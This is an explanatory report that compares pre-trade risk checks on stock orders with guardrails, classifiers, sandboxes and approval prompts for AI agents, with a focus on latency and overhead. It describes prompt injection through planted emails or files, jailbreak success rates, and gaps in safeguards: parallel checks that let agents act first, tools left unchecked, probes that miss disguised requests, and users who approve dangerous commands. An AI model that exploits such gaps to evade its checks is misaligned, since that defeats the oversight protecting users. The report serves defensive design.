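Customers also used a broker's identifier to get volume discounts. In a letter to the SEC, Lime Brokerage (2010) gave the example of Nasdaq, which paid members a rebate for certain orders. The rebate was $0.00295 per share for members that added more than 95 million shares a day and $0.00200 for those that added fewer than 20 million. A firm that added 10 million shares a day could gain up to $9,500 a day by trading under a large broker's identifier. But it could get the same discount if its orders were checked, so the discounts don't explain why firms avoided checks.

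Estimates of how much trading used unfiltered access varied widely. The consultancy Aite Group put it at 38% of US stock trading in 2009, up from 9% in 2005, according to Spicer's *"Naked access" now 38 pct of U.S. trading*. Lime Brokerage also cited an estimate of 10% from Fortis Clearing, a company that sold market access. Lime thought unfiltered access probably made up a much higher share of orders than of trades, since fast traders cancel most of their orders.

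### Competition and the cost of a delay

The SEC reported that some brokers refused to offer unfiltered access because of the risk. It feared that competition would force them to offer it anyway, and raised the possibility of a "race to the bottom" in which brokers cut spending on checks to win customers. It gave no figures for customers lost by careful brokers, so the evidence for this pressure is indirect. The growth in Aite's estimates is consistent with it, as is the position of Lime Brokerage (2010), which said it had never allowed unfiltered access and welcomed the ban. A ban would also have removed an advantage that Lime's competitors had.

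A delay is expensive in this business because traders compete for the same orders. Suppose two firms react to the same price change, and one firm's order would reach the exchange 50 microseconds before the other's. If only the faster firm's broker adds a 200-microsecond check, the slower firm gets the trade, but if both brokers add the check, the faster firm still gets it. Customers would lose much more if their broker acted alone than if a rule applied to every broker. Buying more processors would not help, because they would raise throughput without making any single order arrive sooner.

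Advice from the exchanges had not made checks universal. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) issued guidance on electronic orders in 1989, and in 1992 it told members to have procedures for checking these orders against credit limits, but it let either the broker or the customer set up the controls. The SEC described such guidance as mainly advisory.

Most brokers had some checks by 2010. The SEC estimated that only 5% of the 1,295 affected brokers would have to build a system from scratch. If Aite's estimate was roughly right, a small minority of brokers may have handled a large share of trading without checks, because the customers who cared most about speed also traded the most.

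### What the rule requires

To show the danger, the SEC calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders per second, each for 300 shares at $20, could place 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes. A typing error had already cost Mizuho Securities in Japan at least $225 million in 2005, when a trader who meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen offered 610,000 shares for 1 yen each.

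The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010 and adopted it unanimously on 3 November, with some changes. Before an order leaves for the exchange, the broker's automated checks must reject it if:

- it would take the customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- its price or size is outside set bounds
- it appears to duplicate another order
- it breaks a trading rule that applies before an order is placed, such as a trading halt
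- the customer or broker is not allowed to trade that security

The credit check counts unfilled orders as well as completed trades. For example, a customer with a $10 million limit and $9 million in unfilled orders can't normally place another order for $2 million. WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010), a law firm's summary of the final rule, explains that brokers may in some cases use a model to count unfilled orders at less than full value. This discount matters to fast traders, who often cancel well over 90% of their orders, according to Lime.

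The broker must have "direct and exclusive" control of the checks. It may buy the software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer, and only the broker may decide on changes to the limits. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies.

These are blocking checks: each must finish before the order can leave. Some AI software instead runs checks in parallel, while an action is under way. The SEC had reason to doubt that checks made after an order was sent would be enough. In 2009 an exchange sent Southwest Securities alerts during the day that a firm trading through Southwest had far exceeded its credit limit. Southwest didn't respond in time, the firm kept trading until the end of the day, and Southwest reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million.

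### Delay before and after the rule

The SEC estimated from talks with the industry that risk checks would add 200 to 500 microseconds to previously unfiltered orders. It considered the benefit to the markets worth the delay, and asked whether brokers would now have more reason to make their checks faster.

They did invest in speed. Shortly before the rule took effect, WatersTechnology's *Are FPGAs the Miracle Cure?* reported that the industry seemed to have settled on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) for the checks. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task, so it can check an order without running ordinary software. FPGAs were expensive to buy and manage, and few programmers knew how to use them.

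Lime chose a different mix of hardware and software because it found FPGAs too inflexible, according to A-Team Insight's *Lime Brokerage Rolls LimeDirect Pre-Trade Risk; Minimises Latency, Shuns FPGA Technology*. NanoSpeed made two FPGA products, one for the London Stock Exchange (WatersTechnology, *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE*) and one for the Chicago exchange operator CME (WatersTechnology, *NanoSpeed Launches CME-Certified Ultra-Fast FPGA*).

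| Checks | Delay (microseconds) | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on previously unfiltered orders | 200 to 500 | SEC, from talks with the industry in 2010 |
| Lime's service | under 0.25 in each direction | Seller |
| NanoSpeed's FPGA for London | under 0.5 | Seller |
| NanoSpeed's FPGA for CME | under 0.06 | Seller |

The checks probably became much faster, though perhaps not by the factor of hundreds or thousands that the figures imply. Nobody measured the same system before and after, and the sellers had an interest in reporting low numbers. The SEC's estimate may also cover all the time added by routing an order through a broker's systems, while the later figures seem to cover little more than the checks themselves. In Flanagan (2012), *Hardware Speeds Pre-Trade Risk*, an executive at a company that sold hardware for these checks said that having to choose between speed and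 risk was "a thing of the past".

The SEC adopted the rule when it still estimated the delay at hundreds of microseconds, so a fall in overhead does not explain why checks became universal. The rule probably caused much of the fall. Once every broker had to check orders, a broker could attract customers by running the checks faster but not by skipping them.

The checks also cost money and engineering time. The SEC estimated the total cost at $102.6 million initially and $101.1 million a year after that, or about $79,000 and $78,000 per broker. The technology for a completely new system would cost roughly $270,000. Brokers originally had until July 2011 to comply, but the SEC (2011) gave them longer to build and test the credit and capital limits.

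### Objections to the rule

Lime supported the ban but objected to checking some orders twice. Small brokers often traded through larger ones to get volume discounts, and already checked their customers' orders. The proposal required the larger broker to check them again. A small broker could either accept the extra delay or join the exchange itself and lose the discount. In response, the SEC let the larger broker assign some regulatory checks to a smaller one that knew the customer better. It did not allow this for financial checks, such as credit limits, so those were still done twice.

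Fortis Clearing predicted that the rule would lead professional traders to trade less, which would widen the gap between buying and selling prices and raise costs for ordinary investors, according to The Trade's *SEC’s ‘naked’ access ban risks reduced liquidity*. The SEC acknowledged that slower orders might make prices slower to reflect new information, but gave more weight to protecting investors and market integrity. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, SEC commissioner Casey (2010) urged caution about the indirect effects of changing market rules, but voted for this one and thought its consequences were well understood.

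SIFMA (2010), the largest industry group to comment, represented hundreds of securities firms, banks and asset managers. It supported checks in principle, but its main complaint was that some would be hard to carry out, rather than that they would cause delay. Many customers send series of small, similar orders, so a check for duplicates might reject a genuine order and make the customer miss a good price. The SEC kept the duplicate check anyway. SIFMA also pointed out that insider trading and market manipulation usually become visible only after the trades. The SEC clarified that brokers did not have to look for manipulation immediately.

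The American Bar Association (2010) argued that the rule was much broader than necessary, because the SEC was most concerned about unfiltered access but proposed to regulate every broker with access to an exchange. Knight Capital's loss in 2012 is strong evidence against this objection, because Knight was a broker using its own systems, and a rule that covered only customers with unfiltered access would not have applied to it.

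The rule was still in force in 2025, but part of the debate about it had shifted to who should provide the checks. In 2023 HPR (Hyannis Port Research), a trading technology company, objected to exchanges' plans to offer more of their own checks, calling the plans anti-competitive.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight's automated system sent millions of unintended orders to the market. The system included a router that received large "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders. Feldman, in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the SEC's case, describes how the fault arose:

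1. The router's old code counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete.
2. Knight's programmers moved this counting feature but never retested the old code to see whether it still worked.
3. When Knight later updated the router, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of its servers. Nobody checked the work.

Orders that qualified for a new NYSE programme then triggered the defect, according to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. The router could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending child orders.

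The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), as quoted by Courthouse News, reports that by the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. Knight lost over $460 million, more than four times the SEC's estimate of the rule's annual cost to all brokers combined.

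Rule 15c3-5 already applied to Knight. The SEC (2013) found that Knight's safeguards were inadequate and that Knight had not properly reviewed whether they worked. Each child order may have had a reasonable price and size, so checks on single orders could easily have missed the fault. The share count was meant to stop the router, but it was part of the same code and failed with it. A limit of the kind the rule required, applied to Knight's total position and enforced separately just before orders left for the exchange, could have stopped the orders regardless of what had gone wrong in the router.

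Knight bore the loss itself, so it already had a strong financial reason to maintain good checks. It paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule, less than 3% of what the error had cost it.

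## Content filters and guardrails on AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing its result and choosing the next. Developers surround agents with guardrails, automatic checks on what an agent reads, writes or does. Many guardrails are classifiers, models that label text or actions as allowed or not. Like the risk checks on stock orders, a guardrail may delay every action to stop a few. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, cut the extra computing power used by one set of classifiers from 23.7% to about 1% in roughly a year. Delay has been harder to remove, and some widely used tools let an agent start work, or show its text to users, before the checks finish.

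### The agent loop and where a check can go

Suppose a user asks an agent to find an invoice in their email and pay it. The agent repeats these steps:

1. The model reads the request, its instructions and a record of what it has done so far.
2. It generates text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). The text is either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to search the user's email.
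3. Ordinary software carries out the tool call.
4. The software adds the result to the record, and the model reads it in the next round.

A check can go at any of these points. An input check examines the user's request, and an output check examines the text the model writes. A tool check examines a proposed call and can reject it before anything happens. Another can examine the result, in case an email contains instructions that somebody planted for the agent. (Developers can also restrict what an agent is able to do, with sandboxes or human approval.)

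*SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents, calculates the latency of a step as the model's time plus the tool's time plus the time for each check. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) adds this up over all the steps and notes that a long task can take minutes. Each guarded point is a crossing, like a system call, so the share of time lost can be calculated as it is for operating systems, by multiplying the number of crossings per second by the time each one takes.

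### A latency budget

The figures below are illustrative, not measurements. They assume that each step has to wait for one blocking check of 200 milliseconds.

| Agent | Time for one step | Share of that time the check would take |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 10 seconds | 2% |
| Voice agent that must answer within half a second | 500 milliseconds | 40% |
| Robot controller that sends 50 commands per second | 20 milliseconds | 1,000% |

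A coding agent that takes 100 such steps works for about 17 minutes, and one check per step adds 20 seconds. Even four checks per step would add only 8%. A voice agent, however, has just 500 milliseconds to start replying. One check on the caller's words and another on the reply would take 400 of them, leaving 100 to recognize the speech, generate an answer and start speaking.

The robot controller couldn't work this way. Waiting 200 milliseconds before each command would cut its rate from 50 per second to fewer than five, and a robot moving at one metre per second would travel 20 centimetres during each check. Designers can avoid this by having the guardrail check only the plan, such as picking up a cup, which a language model might choose every few seconds. The inner loop that drives the motors would then need only simple limits on speed and force.

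### Measured delays

Published measurements of guardrail latency differ by a factor of more than 10,000, depending mainly on whether the guardrail runs a language model and how much text that model generates. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) reports 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds per call for fixed-rule checks, such as searching text for forbidden patterns. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber uses on its customer-facing agents. This guardrail runs a language model but needs the model to generate only one token, meaning "allow" or "block".

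*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares two guardrails on an agent that used GPT-5.5 and took 3.75 seconds per step. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, returned only a verdict and added 4% to the time for each step. Safety Sentry, which also writes a reason and can ask the user a question, added 42%. The guardrail in *StepGuard* (2026) took up 7.24% of total task time on simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with about four checks per task.

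| Guardrail | Tokens written per check | Time per check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Uber's guardrail | 1 | 19 to 25 |
| Llama Guard | 3 | 150 |
| StepGuard | 196 | 600 |
| Safety Sentry | 78 | 1,570 |

StepGuard produced more text than Safety Sentry in less time, probably because the test conditions differed. The extra text helps explain why a guardrail stopped an action. When Llama Guard stops an action, a person has to work out the reason, so a faster guardrail can take up more human time.

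*SARC* argues that a check should take no longer than the tool call it covers. It calls asking a second language model about each action "structurally suspect", because this doubles the time per step and the second model is as unpredictable as the one it checks. The objection about time doesn't hold for small classifiers, since Llama Guard added only 4%. Unpredictability is a good reason to use rules wherever a rule can express the limit, such as a maximum payment, but a rule can't recognize every way of asking for something forbidden.

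Guardrails for robots show the same range. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured the total time each guardrail used during a safe task in a simulator. Fixed rules took almost no time, and single classifiers took between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds. A guardrail that held a debate among several models took 9.72 seconds, and one that reasoned about every small action took 22.81 seconds.

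### How a latency target shaped Uber's guardrail

At Uber, an agent cannot start until the request passes a check, and the user cannot see the answer until it passes another. Uber wanted 90% of these checks to finish within 100 milliseconds so that users wouldn't notice them. Models hosted by outside companies could not meet this target consistently, so Uber ran its own.

About 93% of what the classifier reads is the same every time, mostly instructions and policy, so the system saves and reuses its work on that part. It also rejects very long inputs, about 2.1% of traffic, without running the classifier. In tests on a single processor, 90% of checks finished within about 61 milliseconds, not counting network delays. The slowest 1% exceeded 100 milliseconds once the load reached 30 requests per second.

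The target also affected which attacks Uber could stop. Pal and colleagues compared five models before these improvements:

| Model | Median delay (milliseconds) | Legitimate requests approved | Attacks approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 | 49% to 67% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 95 | 99% to 100% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 | 96% to 99% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 | 77% to 84% | 12% |
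| Qwen3-8B | 170 | 85% to 93% | 7% |

The fastest model would have rejected up to half of the legitimate requests. Qwen3-VL-30B let through half as many attacks as the chosen model and approved nearly as many legitimate requests, but it was too slow. Uber reports that in production its guardrail wrongly blocks under 1% and wrongly allows under 2%. However, it checks only the request and the final answer, so it can't stop a harmful tool call in between. Uber lists checking tool calls before they run as future work.

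### How Anthropic reduced the computing overhead

Anthropic built its classifiers to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even when they use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of jailbreak attempts, but it refused too many harmless requests and used so much computing power that it might not have been practical.

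The improved version, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used 23.7% more computing power than Claude alone. In automated tests, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate on users' harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Most of the overhead came from running separate models that read the same text as Claude. Probes avoid this by using activations, the numbers that every layer of a language model produces as it processes each token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds up the results. A high total means the activations resemble those for harmful text. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only this small calculation.

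Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that a probe detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. They also tested cascades, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to an expensive one:

total cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

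Frequent false alarms in the first stage are acceptable because the second stage checks each flagged case before anyone is refused, and only flagged cases take longer. However, an attacker who gets past the first stage never reaches the second, and this early study did not test the probes against people trying to fool them.

Anthropic then combined the two methods. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four systems, taking the computing power of the previous generation as 100:

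| System | Computing power | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cascade formula explains the last step. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the small one uses about a third of that and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the third system uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5%, so the fourth system uses about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. Earlier reductions came partly from newer models and more efficient software.

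Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives two figures with different baselines. The final system is "40 times cheaper" than a single classifier that read prompts and replies together. That classifier used 50% more computing power than the previous generation, while the final system uses 3.5% of what the previous generation did (150 ÷ 3.5 is about 43). The "about 1%" is the computing power the final system adds to running Claude Opus 4.0, so it is the figure to compare with the previous generation's 23.7%. The two are consistent, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%, although the systems guarded different models. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that needs more computing power, so the overhead on a version of Claude that needs less could be higher than 1%.

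The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was an uncertain estimate from a small sample. In the table, refusals fell by only about a third from the previous generation, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, where classifiers judge requests without affecting the replies.

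The lower overhead did not seem to reduce security. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the previous generation, though one case is too few to give a precise rate.

Cunningham and colleagues write that the old overhead and refusal rate had made the classifiers less practical to deploy, which supports the view that overhead restricts adoption. But Anthropic also had a strong reason to accept the overhead. Its safety policy allowed it to release more capable models only if it could reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and it hoped the classifiers would help meet that condition.

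### What cheap screens miss

Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions about overhead in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A cascade of a probe and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlapped. This research informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

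The error measure counted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Attacks are so rare that even a small false alarm rate would affect far more honest users than attackers. This weighting resembles the rule that defences against memory bugs must not crash programs that are working correctly.

One existing type of probe missed 10% of attacks in short prompts but 88% in very long ones, where the harmful part was a tiny fraction of the text. Training the probe on long prompts solved this but was 22 times as expensive. Google's researchers instead designed a probe that scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score, which reduced the misses to 3%. Accuracy on long inputs matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent's record of past steps keeps growing.

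The chosen probe was still worse than a full model at catching harmful requests that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose. It missed 42% of them, while Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. A check with low overhead is easier to run on everything but may be less accurate.

### Letting the agent start before the check finishes

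By default, OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, checks the user's request while the agent runs. OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that this keeps latency low, but that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a check stops it. Developers can instead choose a blocking mode, which makes the agent wait until the checks finish.

Running the check in parallel with the agent, which is the default, is dangerous when the agent can act before the check finishes. Suppose a check takes one second. A coding agent that takes 10 seconds to reach its first tool call will have the result before it acts. A fast agent that is ready to send an email after 0.6 seconds may have sent it by the time the check fails. The parallel default is therefore riskiest for fast agents, which also save the largest share of their time by using it.

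The toolkit also has tool checks, which can reject a call before it runs. Developers have to attach these checks to each tool, and some built-in tools don't support them, including the one that runs shell commands. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, when several agents work in a chain, request checks run only for the first agent and answer checks run only for the agent that gives the final answer.

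Several checks can also run at the same time, as NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* describes for the company's NeMo Guardrails software. If one check takes 100 milliseconds and another takes 150, the user waits about 150 milliseconds instead of 250, and everything is still checked before it goes through.

### Checking text while the model writes it

Chatbots usually stream their replies, showing the text as the model writes it. *SentGuard* (2026) calculates the delay from a guardrail that takes 36 milliseconds to check each sentence, for replies averaging 160 tokens and 16 sentences. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens per second, an average reply takes 1.6 seconds without checks.

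- One check at the end adds 36 milliseconds, but the user sees nothing until the whole reply is ready.
- Pausing to check each sentence adds 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds, or 36%.
- Checking each sentence while the model writes the next adds only 36 milliseconds, for the last sentence.

With the third method, a system could hold back each sentence until it passes the check and still show the first one after 136 milliseconds. The checks would fall behind only if the model wrote more than about 278 tokens per second. A system can therefore stream text without showing any of it unchecked, provided the check is fast and needs only short pieces of text to judge.

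Vendors have chosen different defaults. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a default filter that holds text back and releases it in pieces after checking them. Customers can switch to an asynchronous filter, which adds no delay but may show harmful text before reporting a violation, which it does within about 1,000 characters. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar choice on Amazon's Bedrock service, where holding text back is also the default. OpenAI has a separate library of guardrails, which finishes all checks before showing a reply unless the developer turns streaming on, according to *Streaming vs Blocking*.

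NVIDIA's software also checks the whole reply by default. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* states that if a developer turns on streaming, the default is to send users each piece of text, typically 200 tokens, before checking it.

| Product | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, checks on requests | Agent starts during the check | Agent waits |
| OpenAI's guardrails library | User waits for the whole reply to pass | Text appears during the check |
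| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Text appears in checked pieces | Text appears at once |
| Amazon Bedrock | Text appears in checked pieces | Text appears at once |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails, streaming on | Text appears before the check | Text appears in checked pieces |

Google Cloud also announced a preview version of Model Armor in May 2026 that checks text in a continuous stream, partly for uses that need low latency (*Model Armor release notes*).

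The size of the delay explains why vendors offer faster modes. In a test reported in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, the first text appeared after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. The test compared showing unchecked text immediately with waiting for the entire reply, so it doesn't measure how much time streaming would save if the software checked each piece first.

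Customers can also undo a safe default. Microsoft promoted its asynchronous filter as a "significant" improvement in latency. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the popular programming toolkit AI SDK, tells developers whose text arrives slowly and in big chunks that switching to this filter has worked for some users. It isn't known how many have switched. Developers who switch take on some of the copyright risk, because Microsoft's copyright protection for customers may not cover text that the filter flags late.

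### Voice agents

Voice agents have the tightest latency limits of any common product, but the time it takes to speak a reply leaves some time to check it. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes guardrails that run by default after every 100 characters of the reply. Saying that much aloud takes roughly six or seven seconds, but the model can write it far faster. The Japanese edition of the guide, *音声エージェントの構築*, says a guardrail can therefore often catch a violation before the user hears it.

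A stricter design runs the stages in sequence. Software turns the caller's speech into text, a text agent writes a reply, and the system produces speech only after the reply has passed the checks. OpenAI's *Voice agents* presents this as a way to run policy checks first. The caller waits for each stage, so every check has to fit into the half second or so before a pause feels awkward. In either design, the slowness of speech doesn't help with checking tool calls, because a voice agent can cancel an order while it is still saying that it will.

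### When a late check is good enough

The case for parallel checks is that nearly everything an agent does is harmless. If a guardrail flagged 0.05% of actions, the rate Anthropic found for conversations, a 200-millisecond blocking check would add about 33 minutes of waiting to 10,000 actions in order to stop five of them. Many harmful actions are also reversible. If an agent reads a file or drafts a document for a bad request, the software can discard the work, and a programmer can restore code from an earlier version. The main loss is the computing power spent on the discarded work. OpenAI therefore recommends parallel checks when low latency matters more than avoiding that loss.

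Other actions can't be undone. An agent can't recall a payment or an email, and removing instructions from the screen after two seconds doesn't help if the user has already read them. The average action is a poor guide to the risk, because an attacker will choose harmful and irreversible ones. Stock brokers had the same problem with late warnings. Southwest Securities, for example, failed to act on its alerts in time. Spectre is a closer comparison, because it exploited traces of work that the processor had already discarded.

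Developers can choose between parallel and blocking checks for each type of action. An agent can search and read while a parallel check runs, then wait for a blocking check before it pays, sends or deletes anything. Irreversible actions are usually a small share of the total, so this adds little delay. If steps take a second each and one in 20 waits for a 200-millisecond check, the overhead is 1%, compared with 20% if every step waits. It is hard to decide in advance which tools are safe, because even a web search can leak private data if the agent includes it in the query.

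OpenAI gives stricter advice for agents that do authorized security testing, where a mistake can damage someone else's systems. It tells developers to check the target, the action and the agent's identity before every sensitive tool call, and to refuse the call if the reviewer doesn't answer in time.

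## Sandboxes and approval prompts for AI agents

Guardrails check what an agent is about to do. Developers can also limit what it is able to do by running it in a sandbox, or require a person's approval before it acts. A sandbox uses some computing time and stops some tools from working. An approval prompt uses almost no computing time, but somebody has to stop and read it, and human attention turned out to be scarcer than computing time. In a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only 13.6% of people rejected a clearly dangerous command.

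### How a sandbox confines an agent

A coding agent edits files and runs commands. On a developer's computer, it would normally have all the developer's access. It can do damage by mistake or through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads.

The lightest sandboxes use restrictions built into the operating system. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the one in Claude Code, which works as follows once the user turns it on:

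1. A command can change files only in the project folder.
2. It can read most other files on the computer, except in folders that the settings block.
3. Its network traffic goes through a separate program, a proxy, which allows connections only to approved domains.
4. Any program that the command starts has the same limits.

Anthropic warns that the file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send the user's private keys to an attacker. Without file limits, it could alter system files to get onto the network.

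Containers and virtual machines keep more of the system out of an agent's reach. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude on claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine. Anthropic chose the stronger boundary for Cowork partly because office workers can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe.

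### Start-up time and per-action overhead

Developers have published few measurements of how much these sandboxes slow an agent down. Anthropic calls the overhead of Claude Code's sandbox "minimal" and says some file operations are slightly slower. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, a guide to the company's command-line coding agent, calls container overhead "minimal after first build", and neither description includes a number.

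Start-up time matters much more for short jobs than for long ones. The table compares a two-hour task with a one-second tool call. The first start-up time is the upper limit that Amazon's engineers reported for a Firecracker microVM, and the other two are illustrative.

| Start-up time | Overhead on a two-hour task | Overhead on a one-second tool call |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 seconds | 0.002% | 12.5% |
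| 2 seconds | 0.03% | 200% |
| 30 seconds | 0.4% | 3,000% |

Even a sandbox that starts slowly therefore adds little time if the agent keeps it for the whole task. Suppose the agent instead makes 1,000 tool calls in the two hours and starts a new sandbox for each. Sandboxes that take two seconds to start would add 2,000 seconds, or 28%, while microVMs would add 125 seconds, or 1.7%. Reusing one sandbox is faster but less secure, because anything harmful that one call leaves behind is still there for the next.

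Operating-system restrictions don't require starting a separate machine. If they added an illustrative 10 milliseconds to each command, 1,000 commands over two hours would take 10 seconds longer. Slower system calls would add even less time. gVisor adds about 170 microseconds to a network round trip, which would total 0.17 seconds over 1,000 round trips.

Reliability caused Anthropic more trouble than speed did. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure during start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent could still talk to the user and help fix the problem.

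### User Account Control in Windows Vista

Microsoft tried approval prompts on a large scale long before AI agents, with User Account Control (UAC) in Windows Vista. UAC asked for confirmation before a program could make changes that required administrator rights, such as installing software. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* reports that 75% of PCs had a single account with full administrator rights. Without the prompt, any program on such a PC could have changed the whole system.

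In the first months after Vista's release, users saw at least one prompt in 50% of their sessions, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control*. A session lasted from logon to logoff, up to a maximum of 24 hours. Computerworld reported that people hated the prompts and found them intrusive, although Microsoft had reduced their number before the release.

The prompts also put pressure on software companies, whose customers now saw a warning whenever a program asked for rights it didn't need. By August 2008, the number of applications causing prompts had fallen by 78%, from 775,312 to 168,149, but the share of sessions with a prompt had fallen by only a third, to 33%, according to OSnews' *Rethinking User Account Control*. The share of sessions probably fell less because some widely used programs still caused prompts. Windows' own components caused about 40% of prompts before an update reduced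 them, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to improve UAC in Windows 7* (2008).

Microsoft relaxed the default User Account Control setting in Windows 7. The new default still prompted users when other programs tried to change the computer, but not when users changed Windows settings themselves. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* lists other tasks that ordinary users could do without a prompt, including installing updates from Windows Update and pairing Bluetooth devices. Microsoft promised 29% fewer prompts overall.

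Microsoft weakened UAC's default setting because the prompts interrupted people too often, even though half of all sessions had none. People did not complain about its processing time. The more lasting improvement came from programs that no longer needed administrator rights, which removed prompts without reducing protection.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic expected developers to understand what they were approving, but noticed "approval fatigue" within weeks. Users approved about 93% of prompts in an early count and 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some users faced hundreds of prompts a day.

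Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so they were willing to say no when a question seemed worth their attention.

Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

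Habituation explains the fall from 17% to 5%, but about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so showing fewer prompts would not have made most of them careful. The study may exaggerate the problem, because the testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose.

Many users avoided the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve certain shell commands automatically. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts turned off. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted the agent more often. This can be a sensible way to supervise an agent if the user notices problems before the agent does something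 irreversible.

### Can a sandbox reduce total overhead?

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October. In its main mode, commands inside the sandbox run without approval, and the user sees a prompt only when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits. Anthropic reports that this reduced prompts by 84%.

By reducing approval prompts, a sandbox can easily save more time than it uses. Suppose a two-hour task produces 100 prompts and the user takes 10 seconds to answer each. The prompts take 1,000 seconds, or 14% of the task. Cutting their number by 84% reduces this to 160 seconds. That saves 840 seconds, 28 times the length of even a 30-second start-up. The saving is larger if the user is away, because one unanswered prompt can stop the agent for an hour. On these assumptions, the sandbox makes the whole task faster despite its own overhead,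 much as Site Isolation let Chrome remove slower defences.

The main objection is that sandboxes also block useful work. According to Anthropic's documentation, Docker and the file-watching tool Watchman don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. On Google's developer forum, a user of Antigravity, another Google coding tool, described a worse problem in *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules*. The sandbox blocked every file that the project's version-control system was set to ignore, including the project's own copy of Python. One workaround was to turn off the ignore list except when saving a version of the code. The blogger DeepakNess turned on Antigravity's sandbox but turned it off again after it repeatedly asked him to run the same repair command.

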